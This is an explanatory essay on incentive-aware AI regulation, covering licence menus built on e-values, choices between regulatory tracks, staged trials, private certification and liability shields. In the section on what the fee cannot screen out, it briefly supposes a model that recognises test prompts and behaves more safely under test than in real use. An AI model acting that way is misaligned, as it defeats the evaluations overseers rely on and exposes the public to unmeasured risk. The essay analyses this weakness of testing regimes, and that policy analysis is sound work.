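Suppose a trial costs $10 million and an ineffective drug has a 1 in 20 chance of passing it. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to get back $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to get back $50 million, for a profit of $40 million. The company breaks even on average when approval is worth $200 million, or 20 times the cost of the trial.

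Suppose there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and companies submit them all. On average, one ineffective drug and 0.8 effective drugs pass, so 56% of approved drugs do not work, even though the test is as accurate as before. If the regulator cut the false-pass rate to 0.5%, the billion-dollar gamble would lose money again.

According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), ordinary hypothesis tests are not incentive-compatible because they do not discourage applicants who know their product does not work.

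Bates and colleagues also looked at simplified versions of the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), assuming that the final trials cost $50 million. Dividing that cost by the chance that a placebo passes gives the value at which testing a placebo becomes profitable:

| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval value at which the gamble pays |
|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
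| One trial with a stricter cut-off | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| One success in two trials | 4.94% | about $1 billion |

A typical drug earns $1 billion to $10 billion if approved, so the two-trial rule deters the gamble for all but the biggest sellers. The loosest rule is more lenient than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

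These figures leave out other deterrents, such as lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for a drug with weak evidence. They also depend on the choice of drugs. An earlier analysis by Tetenov concluded that a false-pass rate of up to 15% would still deter companies with an average drug. Bates and colleagues are more worried because they consider unusually cheap trials and unusually profitable drugs.

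### An entry fee and a capped licence

Singh and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (March 2026, revised July 2026). The regulator announces an entry fee, C, and a menu of licences. An AI provider chooses a licence and pays the fee, and the regulator then tests the provider's model. Each licence is a function, π, that converts the test evidence, Z, into the revenue the provider may earn, from zero up to a cap, R. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026), which builds on the same framework, emphasises that the two sides agree on the cost and the reward before anyone generates the data.

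Write P for the distribution of evidence that a model produces and E for the average over that distribution. Obedience, which deters providers of bad models, and feasibility, which attracts providers of good ones, can then be written as:

- Obedience: if P is non-compliant, E[π(Z)] ≤ C for every licence on the menu
- Feasibility: if P is compliant, E[π(Z)] > C for at least one licence on the menu

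Both conditions assume that the provider's outside option is worth nothing.

The simplest licence is worth R if the model passes and nothing if it fails. Let α be the false-pass rate, the highest chance that any non-compliant model has of passing. Such a model then earns at most αR on average, so obedience requires αR ≤ C, or:

α ≤ C/R

A compliant model has to pass more often than C/R, since otherwise its provider would stay away too. If an approved developer may keep everything it earns, R is simply its deployment value. The regulator then has to tighten the test or raise the fee as that value grows:

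| Deployment value | Highest false-pass rate with a $10 million fee | Fee needed with a 5% false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | $5 million |
| $1 billion | 1% | $50 million |
| $3 billion | 0.33% | $150 million |
| $30 billion | 0.033% | $1.5 billion |

Tightening the test is usually the better option. A stricter pass mark also rejects more good models, but a longer test can make up for that. Under the usual normal approximation, cutting the false-pass rate from 5% to 0.33% while still passing 80% of good models takes about twice as many test prompts, and cutting it to 0.033% takes about three times as many. For a developer with billions of dollars at stake, a few thousand more prompts cost far less than a $150 million fee.

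The fee has to apply to every attempt, because a developer can produce many variants of a model cheaply. At a 5% false-pass rate, a developer that paid a single fee for 14 independent attempts would have a better than even chance of passing at least once.

When approval is worth little, the limit C/R can be too generous. If R is only five times C, a false-pass rate of 20% deters a developer that knows its model is bad. Bates and colleagues regard the standard 5% cut-off as needlessly strict in this case. In their numerical example, an effective drug wins approval 26% of the time with a 5% cut-off and 56% of the time with a 20% cut-off. But C/R depends on the size of the market, not on the harm a bad product could do. Letting one in five dangerous models through is acceptable only if almost every developer of such a model knows it is dangerous and stays away. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*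 (2025) instead models a regulator that chooses its cut-off to minimise a combination of wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections, while the applicant decides whether to take part.

### Letting the developer choose its own test

Only the developer knows R, the value of deploying its model. Bates and colleagues therefore have the regulator offer every licence that satisfies obedience and let the applicant choose, so the regulator doesn't need to ask for R. With a $10 million fee, a developer that hopes to earn $3 billion has to choose a licence whose test a non-compliant model would pass at most one time in 300. A developer that expects only $100 million can choose a licence whose test has a false-pass rate of 10%, but that licence caps its revenue at $100 million. Neither developer gains by understating its deployment value.

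Each licence on this menu is worth the fee multiplied by an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the product is non-compliant. Bates and colleagues prove that a regulator who wants the best result in the worst case should offer only licences of this kind. If the share of non-compliant applicants could be close to 100%, any licence that is profitable for them does more harm than good in the worst case.

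This works only if the regulator can enforce the revenue limit. Otherwise, a developer could choose the lenient test meant for small markets and still earn $3 billion. The FDA does not cap drug companies' prices or profits, but an AI regulator would have to work out how much of a company's revenue comes from one model, then stop sales or collect the excess. Working out that share is hard when the model is part of a search engine or an office suite.

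### Which rules a licence can enforce

Singh and colleagues prove that some safety requirements cannot satisfy obedience and feasibility together, whatever licences the regulator offers. Let P₀ be the set of evidence distributions that the requirement treats as non-compliant. Their Theorem 3.5 is:

a menu with obedience and feasibility exists ⇔ P₀ is closed and convex

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set, so if P and Q are in P₀, the set of non-compliant distributions, then so is λP + (1 − λ)Q for every λ between 0 and 1. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, so a model exactly on the threshold must count as non-compliant.

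In one direction of the proof, a licence's expected value for a mixture of two models is the weighted average of its expected values for the two models. If both values are at most C, the average is too. No licence can therefore attract the mixture while deterring both models. In the other direction, if P₀ is closed and convex, then for every compliant model there is some score that is higher on average for that model than for any non-compliant one. The regulator can rescale this score into a licence worth more than C to that model's provider and at most C to every non-compliant provider.

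For example, suppose a rule requires a model to refuse more than 80% of dangerous requests about hacking and more than 80% about biology. Model A refuses 100% of the hacking requests and 70% of the biology requests, while Model B refuses 70% of the hacking requests and 100% of the biology requests. Both fail, but a service that sends each request to A or B with equal probability refuses 85% of each kind on average and passes.

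An honest developer whose single model refuses 85% of each kind would produce the same evidence as this service. If the regulator sets its licences so that A and B cannot expect to recover the fee, the honest developer cannot either.

A checklist of separate minimums often has this problem because a model fails if it falls short on any one item. Two models can fail on different items while a mixture of them passes both. A rule that sets a minimum for a model's worst score across several groups has the same problem. In the example, the worst score is 70% for A, 70% for B and 85% for the mixture.

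More generally, suppose a model complies when a measure r exceeds a threshold τ. Singh and colleagues show that licences can enforce this rule at every threshold only if r is quasi-convex, meaning that a mixture never scores higher than the better of its ingredients:

r(λP + (1 − λ)Q) ≤ max{r(P), r(Q)}

The measure must also be lower semi-continuous, which ensures that P₀ is closed. A plain average meets both conditions.

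Singh and colleagues suggest two repairs. In the first, the regulator treats every mixture of non-compliant models as non-compliant too. This makes the non-compliant set convex but also excludes acceptable models. In the example, the two 80% minimums would become a requirement that the scores total more than 180%, so even a model with 90% on both would fail. With five minimums of 80%, the average score would have to exceed 96%.

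Alternatively, the regulator can replace the checklist with a weighted average. This excludes fewer good models but, like the auction's single score, lets a strong result on one risk offset a weak result on another. With equal weights and a threshold of 80%, model A would pass with an average of 85%, even though it answers 30% of dangerous biology requests.

Checklists are more usable than the theorem suggests, though, because it concerns a licence that depends on a single draw from the model's evidence distribution. A long test with many separate prompts gives the regulator more evidence. With 1,000 prompts of each kind and a pass mark of 82%, model A has practically no chance of passing, while a model that refuses 85% of each kind passes about 99% of the time. This pass mark disadvantages developers whose models are only just above 80%, because these models will usually fail. A longer test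 narrows the range of models affected but never eliminates it.

### Licences that grow with the evidence

A licence can also gain or lose value with each test result. The provider starts with a licence worth its fee and bets part of it on the next result. After n results, the licence is worth:

min{C × (1 + λ₁(h₁ − τ)) × … × (1 + λₙ(hₙ − τ)), R}

Here h₁ is the score on the first test, τ is the average score that the rule requires, and λ₁ is the stake that the provider chooses before seeing the result. The stakes must be small enough that the licence's value never becomes negative.

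Suppose the rule requires more than 80% safe responses, with a score of 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. A developer that expects 90% gets the fastest long-run growth with a stake of 0.625. Each safe response then multiplies the licence's value by 1.125, and each unsafe one halves it. If only 80% of the model's responses are safe, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, so the developer cannot expect to gain, and below 80% the licence loses value on average.

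If the developer is right that its model is safe 90% of the time, the licence's value typically grows by about 3.7% per result and reaches 300 times the fee after about 155 results. A model worth ten times as much would need about 63 more results. Models near the threshold take far longer. One that is safe 82% of the time needs about 4,400 results to reach the same multiple, even with the best stake.

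A non-compliant model's licence has at most a one-in-300 chance of ever reaching 300 times the fee, however long testing continues. In an ordinary test, a developer that keeps adding data until it passes can push the false-pass rate well above its nominal level. With a growing licence, the developer may stop or continue whenever it likes. Bates and colleagues extend their own scheme similarly, letting a company pay for further batches of data and leave with whatever licence it has built up.

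For this kind of licence to work, the regulator must express its requirement as an average score that it can measure, but it does not need to list every unacceptable model. Showing that a model meets the requirement takes a lot of testing when even rare failures are unacceptable. With a licence whose value reaches 300 times the fee, a developer would need about 57,000 safe responses in a row to show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 requests.

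A growing licence gives developers little reason to do more than comply. A safer model reaches the cap sooner, but further safety adds nothing to the licence after that. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that feasibility alone does not encourage improvement beyond the requirement. An appendix to the March version argues that licences reward improvement whenever better evidence is always worth more, but that is not quite right if improvement means a lower average error. One model might make an error of 0.5 on every test, while another makes an error of 0 on half the tests and 1.2 on the rest. The first has the lower average error, but a licence that gains most of its value from errors below 0.4 is worth more for the second.

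### Three small experiments

Singh and colleagues first simulated a provider that mixes three prohibited distributions over three outcomes. Each distribution gives two of the outcomes a probability of 0.35 and the third 0.30, and mixing them equally makes every outcome equally likely. A regulator that compared the evidence with the three distributions one at a time granted the provider a licence, but a regulator that also prohibited all mixtures of them refused it.

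The mixture differs so little from its component distributions that the licence's value takes at least 1,155 results to grow twentyfold. Whether the first regulator made a mistake depends on why it prohibited the three distributions. If it cares only about long-run averages, the mixture may be acceptable. If each component is dangerous by itself, mixing them doesn't make them safe, and the regulator should have prohibited mixtures from the start.

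The second experiment used Waterbirds, a set of images that a model has to sort into waterbirds and landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water, so a model can do well by using the background instead of the bird. The researchers compared a conventionally trained model, which often relies on the background, with one trained to do well on the group of images it classifies worst. The regulator's prohibited set contained mixtures of a conventionally trained model and random guessing.

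The regulator charged a fee of 15, capped the licence's value at 250, and used the first 300 samples to find the prohibited distribution closest to the model's own. The better model's licence then rose in value to the cap, while the conventional model's licence was never worth enough to recover the fee. Almost all the difference came from hard images, such as waterbirds on land. This shows that the method can work on real images, but the regulator's task was easy because it had built its prohibited set from the same kind of model it had to detect. A model that relied on a different shortcut might have fallen outside the set.

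In the third experiment, a simulation, providers had to keep the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions below 0.6, a very lenient standard that allows a model to favour 10% of one group and 69% of the other. The regulator had no list of unfair models and used a growing licence based on the difference between pairs of individual predictions. That difference overstates the gap between the groups, so the test was stricter than the rule. Non-compliant providers could not expect to profit, but compliant ones began to take part only when their gap fell to about 0.45. A provider with a gap of 0.55 met the rule but would have lost money by applying.

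### What the fee cannot screen out

The incentive depends on the developer's beliefs about its model, and those beliefs may be wrong. A developer that believes its dangerous model is safe will pay the fee and apply. Bates and colleagues concede that drug companies seldom know whether their drugs work. AI developers, too, often discover what their models can do only after release. The fee does not deter honest mistakes, so the only protection against them is a low false-pass rate on the test. This is a reason to set α well below C/R when a mistake could be catastrophic.

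A risk-averse provider is even less willing than a risk-neutral one to gamble on a bad model, as Bates and colleagues show, although it may also hold back a good one. The danger comes from companies with little to lose. A start-up that will go bankrupt without a release may spend its last $10 million on the fee, because its investors would lose that money anyway. Later fines would not deter it either. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) derives an upper limit on the share of false approvals when applicants differ in their attitude to risk. No regulator can guarantee a lower limit without further assumptions about how applicants behave and what they believe.

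The calculations also assume that test results are independent, which is often unrealistic for language models. A hundred prompts about the same chemical may all succeed or fail together. Suppose the regulator treats every prompt as a separate bet, but the prompts come in groups of ten, and all ten prompts in a group have the same result. A model that is safe 80% of the time should only break even on average, but the value of its licence grows by a factor of 3.2 with each group it passes, and the average multiplier per group is about 2.6. The model has a 33% chance of passing five groups in a row, which takes its licence past 300 times the fee. If the results were independent, its chance of reaching that value would be at most one in 300. The regulator could prevent this by counting each group as one result, but it would need to know which prompts belong together.

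Longer tests offer no protection if a model behaves differently under test than in use. Suppose a model can recognise test prompts and gives safe responses to 90% of them, but to only 60% of similar requests from the public. Its licence grows just as fast as that of a model that is 90% safe in use, and more testing only makes approval more certain. The limit C/R covers only models that pass by chance, so it doesn't apply here. A developer that knows about the difference has a strong incentive to apply, and the higher its deployment value, the less reason it has to look for such a difference.

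Singh and colleagues mention that regulators could collect evidence over time by monitoring a model's live traffic. This evidence would reflect actual use much more closely, but regulators would be collecting it while the public was already exposed to the model. Someone would also have to judge which of millions of private conversations were harmful. For rare and severe misuse, regulators might get no informative evidence until the harm that the licence was supposed to prevent had already happened.

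## Letting developers choose between regulatory tracks

The licence menus described above let a developer choose how strict a test to take. In March 2026, the Harvard economist Roland Fryer, in *The Economics of Regulating AI*, proposed letting companies choose the type of regulation as well. A regulator would offer several tracks, each with its own duties and penalties. The regulator often cannot observe a company's true costs, motives or daily conduct, but it could learn something about them from the track the company chooses.

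His example has two tracks. The first gives a company lighter compliance duties in return for full transparency to a certified auditor, which would be a small burden for a safe company but would ruin one with something to hide. The second requires no disclosure but imposes strict liability, so the company pays for any harm it causes even if it was careful, with penalties that match the actual harm to society. A risky company that pretended to be safe would fail the audit, so it chooses liability. Opt-in certification in California's SB 813 and the European Union's voluntary code of practice also let companies choose between routes.

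Fryer's case against uniform rules draws on his work with companies. He says some dropped hiring algorithms that selected on merit better than people did, because the legal exposure wasn't worth it. This evidence is anecdotal, and hiring software is very different from frontier AI, but the argument for offering a menu of regulatory tracks doesn't depend on this example.

### The theory of menus

Economists first worked out such menus for monopolies. In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, Baron and Myerson (1982) considered a regulator who asks a firm to report its costs and sets its price and subsidy based on the report. The regulator chooses these terms to maximise expected social welfare, subject to the participation and incentive constraints. Each possible report leads to its own price and subsidy, so asking for a report amounts to offering a menu.

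In Baron and Myerson's model, the firm cannot change its costs. In 1986, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole let the firm lower its costs through effort, and they developed the theory in their 1993 book *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation*. Their regulator sees what the firm spends but not how hard it tries to save money, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) explains. A firm that can easily cut its costs chooses a contract with a high price and little reimbursement, because it keeps what it saves, while a firm with high costs that are hard to cut chooses one that reimburses most of its spending.

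### Two developers and two tracks

Suppose a regulator offers AI developers a fast track and a slow track. On the fast track, a developer releases its model at once, may have to pay a fee T, and is liable for any harm. On the slow track, inspectors examine the model first and the developer fixes the problems they find. The developer is then not liable for later harm.

Write v for what the model earns if the developer releases it after inspection, and s for the extra it earns from immediate release. Let h be the liability the developer expects on the fast track and k the cost of inspection and repairs on the slow one. Subscript 1 marks a low-risk developer and subscript 2 a high-risk one. If the outside option is worth nothing, the regulator gets the low-risk developer onto the fast track and the high-risk developer onto the slow one when:

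- Participation, low-risk: v + s − h₁ − T ≥ 0
- Participation, high-risk: v − k₂ ≥ 0
- Incentive, low-risk: v + s − h₁ − T ≥ v − k₁
- Incentive, high-risk: v − k₂ ≥ v + s − h₂ − T

The two incentive constraints combine into one condition:

h₁ − k₁ ≤ s − T ≤ h₂ − k₂

The value v drops out because the developer earns it on either track. The condition can hold only if h₂ − h₁ is at least k₂ − k₁, meaning that being risky adds at least as much to a developer's liability as to its inspection costs. If both developers had the same costs on each track, they would have the same preferences, and the regulator could not tell them apart by their choices.

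For example, suppose an accident would do $5 billion of harm. The low-risk model has a 1% chance of causing one and the high-risk model a 10% chance, so the developers expect to pay $50 million and $500 million. Inspection and repairs cost them $50 million and $150 million. After inspection, either model would earn $800 million. With no fee for the fast track, the developers' gains in millions of dollars are:

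| Value of early release | Low-risk, fast | Low-risk, slow | High-risk, fast | High-risk, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 950 | 750 | 500 | 650 |
| 350 | 1,100 | 750 | 650 | 650 |
| 600 | 1,350 | 750 | 900 | 650 |

When early release is worth $200 million, the low-risk developer takes the fast track and the high-risk developer accepts inspection. At $350 million, the high-risk developer is indifferent between the two tracks. Above that, both developers take the fast track, and the riskier model reaches the public without inspection. At the $250 million a month assumed earlier for Google's model, a seven-week inspection would cost about $400 million in sales, which is enough for a high-risk developer to choose the fast track.

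The low-risk developer keeps some surplus even if the regulator tries to take all of it. Suppose the regulator starts from the first row, charges every applicant $650 million, and adds $200 million for the fast track. The high-risk developer then breaks even. The low-risk developer still gains $100 million, because it could choose inspection, where its repairs would cost $100 million less than the high-risk developer's. More generally, any menu that keeps the high-risk developer in the market leaves the low-risk one with at least k₂ − k₁, which economists call an information rent.

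Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, give two reasons why regulators in these models try to limit such rents. Regulators may care more about consumers than about shareholders, or they may find it costly to raise the money from taxpayers. The second reason matters less here, because the safer developer's reward is an earlier release, which customers pay for.

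### Keeping the developers apart as deployment value grows

A fee for the fast track can separate the high-risk and low-risk developers again. When early release is worth $600 million, any fee between $250 million and $600 million leads the high-risk developer to choose inspection while the low-risk one stays on the fast track. To set the fee, the regulator has to know the value of early release to within $350 million. The regulator could also speed up inspections, which directly reduces s, the value of early release.

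Neither remedy works reliably if the developers value early release differently. Suppose the high-risk developer leads the market and would gain $900 million from releasing at once, while the low-risk one would gain only $100 million. The regulator then needs a fee of at least $550 million to deter the first developer and at most $100 million to avoid deterring the second, so no fee can do both. With a fee of $300 million, the low-risk developer waits for inspection and the high-risk one releases at once, the opposite of what the regulator wants. Each developer's choice of track is then better evidence of how much it has to gain than of how dangerous its model is.

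Fryer's menu sorts developers in the opposite direction, with low-risk developers choosing the audited track and high-risk developers choosing liability. Both tracks cost a high-risk developer more, so the menu works only if higher risk raises the cost of the audit by more than it raises the cost of liability. Suppose the audit would cost the low-risk developer $20 million and the high-risk one $600 million, including the expected penalty for what the auditor finds. If liability would again cost them $50 million and $500 million, the low-risk developer prefers the audit and the high-risk developer prefers liability. If auditors found hidden problems only half as often, the audit would cost the high-risk developer about $310 million. It would then also choose the audited track and get the lighter duties meant for low-risk developers.

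A higher deployment value can help Fryer's menu work. If a failed audit blocks release, a risky developer that chooses the audit risks all its expected earnings, whereas on the liability track it is certain to be able to release the model. The more the model would earn, the less attractive the audit becomes to that developer, provided the auditor is competent and honest. The effect of deployment value on a menu therefore depends on whether the stricter track can prevent release or only delay it.

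### A trial before approval

A menu of regulatory tracks can reveal only what developers already know. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that neither developers nor the regulator know how much harm a model will do, and that developers are at least as optimistic as the rest of society. In their model, the regulator chooses the track. It either allows immediate release or limits the AI model to a trial with a set number of users. After the trial, it allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the AI model, depending on the results.

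Suppose a model is worth $10 to each user, and the regulator expects each person's use to cause $14 of harm to others. Releasing it to everyone would lose $4 per user. A trial could show whether the true harm is $4 or $24, which the regulator considers equally likely. The regulator would allow full release if the harm is $4, for a gain of $6 per user, and withdraw the model if the harm is $24. Being able to decide with this information is worth $3 per potential user on average.

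Guerreiro and colleagues let the chance of learning the answer rise with the number of trial users, m. It equals (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that guarantees an answer and α is below 1, so each additional user reveals less than the one before. In a population of N, the best trial size is:

m = κ × min{(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), 1}

Here Λ is the value of the information per potential user divided by the net cost per trial user, multiplied by the weight of the later period relative to the trial period. In the example, with equal weights, Λ is 3/4. Suppose N is 100 million and α is 1/2. If a million users are enough to settle the question for certain, the trial should have that many. If only release to the whole population would settle it for certain, the trial should have about 14 million users, which gives a 37.5% chance of an answer.

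A Pigouvian tax, the usual economic remedy for harm to others, charges the company for that harm. It fails here because the developer and the regulator disagree about how likely the harm is to be low. Suppose the developer puts that chance at 95%. If it has to pay for actual harm after it occurs, it expects to pay only $5 per user and releases the model to everyone. If the regulator instead charges $14 per user in advance, the developer wants a trial, but one that is too large. It is confident of a good result, so it values the information at $5.70 per potential user instead of $3. When only full release guarantees an answer, it would choose about 51 million trial users.

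A tax adjusted to the developer's beliefs would correct this. But the regulator cannot observe those beliefs, and a developer would claim to be more pessimistic than it is, because pessimists would pay less.

A limit of 14 million users solves the problem without any such report. Every developer that is at least as optimistic as society wants a trial at least that large, so it uses the full allowance. After the trial, every developer also wants full release whenever society does. The regulator therefore only has to hold developers back, which it can do without knowing how optimistic they are, and so the two-stage policy reaches the social optimum. A tax that confiscated all revenue from a trial of any other size would work equally well, so limits are better than ordinary per-user taxes but not better than every possible tax.

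The regulator still needs to know what users gain from the model, how much harm to expect, and how much a trial of a given size would reveal. It must also be able to count users and enforce a withdrawal. Guerreiro and colleagues define the optimal trial using society's beliefs, which the regulator shares, so if society underestimates a risk, the trial they call optimal is too large.

If a release cannot be reversed, the best policy in the paper's model is to allow AI models whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest, without a trial. The paper represents this case by giving the later period no weight, which makes information worthless by assumption. In practice, a developer planning to publish a model's weights, which it could not later recall, could first run a trial on its own servers, and a regulator could still learn something useful from that trial before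 the release.

Deployment value matters less for this policy than for the menu because the developer has no track to choose, although a more valuable product gives its developer more reason to exceed the limit secretly. The model has a single developer with no rivals and no foreign market to move to, and its product's risk is fixed, so it cannot show whether a long trial would drive a developer away or encourage it to make its product safer.

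### Few developers, unsure of their own risks

As with the licences, developers choose a track based on how risky they believe their models are. Suppose the high-risk developer in the earlier example mistakenly puts its chance of an accident at 1% instead of 10%. It then expects to pay $50 million in damages instead of $500 million, so it takes the fast track even when early release is worth only $200 million. As a result, the fast track, which is meant for safe developers, also attracts overconfident ones. A mandatory trial avoids this problem because the regulator decides who has to run one.

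A trial might not reveal the most serious dangers. If one person in 10 million would use a model to attempt a catastrophic attack, a trial with a million randomly chosen users has only about a 10% chance of including such a person. Developers often choose trusted users for early access, which lowers the chance further. Testers who deliberately try to misuse the model could find some of the dangers a trial would miss, but Guerreiro and colleagues leave such testing out of their formal model for simplicity.

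Frontier models also go out of date quickly, which reduces the benefit of learning about them. If the weight on the later period in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the best trial shrinks from 14 million users to under 1 million and has only about a 9% chance of producing an answer.

Guerreiro and colleagues write that when they first presented the paper, people often found it implausible that a firm would restrict a release to learn about its risks. They now point to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which is a good example of a developer limiting a release without a regulator's order. In their model, though, an unregulated developer does this only if it expects to bear enough of the harm itself, and even then its trial is larger than would be best for society.

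The small number of developers also makes the menu harder to design. Baron and Myerson's regulator maximises expected welfare, so it needs to know how likely each level of cost is. A handful of companies with rapidly changing products provide little evidence for estimating these probabilities. Guo and Shmaya (2025) study the same problem for a regulator who wants a policy that works fairly well in all circumstances, which seems a more realistic aim for frontier AI.

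In the classical models, the regulator also makes a single offer that the firm can only accept or reject. Armstrong and Sappington say that economists generally assume this "for technical convenience rather than for realism". A government that wants a leading AI company to stay in the country may have to negotiate, and the company can then press for an easier fast track.

A government also cannot easily pay a large AI company to accept stricter terms. In *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, Amador and Bagwell (2022) remove payments between regulator and firm from Baron and Myerson's model. They find that a price cap is often the best policy, and that the best cap can be low enough to make high-cost firms leave the market. An AI regulator that cannot pay developers might likewise do better to let some of them leave than to design a track that suits everyone.

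### When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

Liability separates high-risk from low-risk developers only if they expect to pay it. Suppose the high-risk developer is a start-up that would go bankrupt after paying $2 billion. That limit lowers its expected liability from $500 million to $200 million. Inspection would cost it $350 million ($150 million in repairs and fees and $200 million in lost early sales), so it takes the fast track. Under Fryer's menu, a company that cannot pay for the harm it might do also has a strong reason to choose the liability track, which requires no disclosure. The regulator might then learn about the danger only after the harm had occurred.

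The regulator could open the liability track only to developers that can prove they could pay $5 billion. The start-up would then have to be inspected. Insurance could provide the proof for some companies, although Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies. If *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* is right to doubt that the major AI developers are too poor to pay, the problem may be limited to smaller companies for ordinary harms.

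No developer could pay for the full harm of a catastrophe. Suppose an accident would do $500 billion of harm, but either developer could pay at most $5 billion. Their expected payments are the same as in the original example, so when early release is worth $200 million, the low-risk developer still chooses the fast track and the high-risk one still chooses inspection. But the low-risk model now has a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of harm, an expected cost of $5 billion, while its developer would earn only $1 billion from releasing it. Unless the model brings its users very large benefits, the regulator should not allow the release, even though the menu has correctly sorted the developers by risk.

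Guerreiro and colleagues examine the same problem by capping the tax in each period at the developer's sales revenue. With this cap, a tax on actual harm leads to premature release even when the developer and regulator agree about the risks, because the developer ignores damage above the cap. A tax on expected harm leads to the right decision after the trial but makes the trial too large. Their two-stage policy still works because it limits the number of users directly and does not rely on the developer's ability to pay.

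Even that policy assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users. In the model, the first few users of a trial add little expected harm and provide a lot of information, so the formula always recommends some trial when immediate release is too risky. If a single user could cause a catastrophe, a small trial might carry much of the danger of a full release, and the regulator would need evidence from secure testing before allowing any public trial.

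## Private certifiers and California's SB 813

A menu of regulatory tracks still requires people who can inspect frontier models, and governments employ few of them. Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose in *Regulatory Markets* that governments license private companies to do this work. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, a developer that the licensed companies would regulate. They posted the first version of the idea in December 2019 and expanded it in 2023.

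In their scheme, the government sets the outcome it wants, either as a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or as a principle, such as a reasonably low incidence of accidents. A private regulator gets a licence by showing that its methods achieve that outcome, and the government audits it afterwards. Every developer must hire a licensed regulator but may choose which one. That regulator writes the detailed requirements, checks whether the developer follows them and penalises violations.

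Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to solve two problems. Legislatures cannot turn their aims into technical rules quickly enough, and if they leave the rules to industry, companies make choices about values that voters should control. Competition between private regulators is meant to produce better and cheaper ways of testing AI, which Hadfield and Clark think the public sector is unlikely to develop. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so a developer could use the same regulator in each.

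The scheme works best when the government can measure the outcome, as it can with fraud. Catastrophes are too rare to measure this way. Suppose the government tolerates one catastrophic accident per 1,000 models per year and ten frontier models are in use. Even if a private regulator's models had ten times that accident rate, the first accident would take ten years on average. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead of its results, which would require much of the expertise it hoped to get from the regulator.

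### Opting in for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) keeps the competing private bodies but drops the obligation to use one. A developer may opt in to oversight by a government-authorised body, which checks that the developer meets a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer is protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for harm, usually after a lawsuit) for its customers' misuse of its models.

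If a criminal used a certified developer's model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital could not recover its losses from the developer. The protection doesn't extend to civil-rights or consumer-protection law, and Ball would add civil-rights claims only if the private bodies also began to police algorithmic bias. The protection also seems to exclude harm that involves no misuse by a customer, such as an attack by the developer's own AI agents during a test.

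Developers might also gain a way to share safety techniques. Ball points out that AI companies risk breaking antitrust law if they share these techniques directly, and that a private body could pass the information between them.

Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer's outside option is to release its model without certification. Write h for the liability it then expects and h′ for the liability it expects once certified. Let g be the profit from customers who buy only from certified developers, s the profit from quicker sales (for example, because business customers skip their own safety reviews), and c the cost of certification. This cost includes the certifier's fee, any delay, and safety work beyond what the developer would have done anyway. With v again standing for deployment value, the developer compares:

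- Without certification: v − h
- With certification: v + g + s − h′ − c

It opts in when:

(h − h′) + g + s ≥ c

Deployment value cancels out, as it does in the choice between tracks. It still matters indirectly, because a developer whose model has more customers can gain more sales and usually faces a greater risk of lawsuits.

### Why full protection removes the reason to do more

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares lawsuits and safety rules as ways of controlling risk. Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than the regulator does, while rules work better when companies could not pay for all the harm they might cause or could escape being sued. Shavell concluded that society should generally use both, and that following the rules should not by itself free a company from liability. Some companies are riskier than average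 or can take extra precautions cheaply, and the regulator cannot tell which. If compliance protected these companies from lawsuits, they would do only what the rules require.

Suppose that misuse of a model could do $1 billion of harm, and that without safeguards there is a 10% chance of this happening. Meeting the certifier's standard costs $20 million and cuts the chance to 4%. An extra safeguard costs another $15 million and cuts it to 1%. A developer that is liable for all the harm expects to pay:

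- $100 million with no safeguards
- $60 million if it only meets the standard
- $45 million if it also adds the extra safeguard

The developer therefore adds the extra safeguard, which also gives society the lowest total cost. If certification removed all liability, the developer would pay $20 million to meet only the standard and $35 million to add the safeguard as well, so it would drop the safeguard. Certification would save the developer $25 million but raise the expected harm from $10 million to $40 million.

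If the standard itself required the extra safeguard, full protection would not make the model less safe. The developer would spend $35 million on safety, $10 million less than its total cost without certification. Ball's heightened standard of care might achieve this, but the certifier would have to know the right level for each developer and update its standard as models changed.

A partial shield is the obvious compromise. If a certified developer still has to pay some share of the harm, the extra safeguard saves it that share of $30 million. The safeguard costs $15 million, so the developer uses it when the share is at least half. In millions of dollars, the results are:

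| Liability that remains after certification | Safety spending | Expected harm | Developer's gain, before the certifier's fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| 25% | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| 60% | 35 | 10 | 4 |
| All | 35 | 10 | 0 |

A shield weak enough to preserve the extra safeguard is worth at most $5 million to this developer. If the certifier charges more than that, the developer won't opt in unless customers make up the difference.

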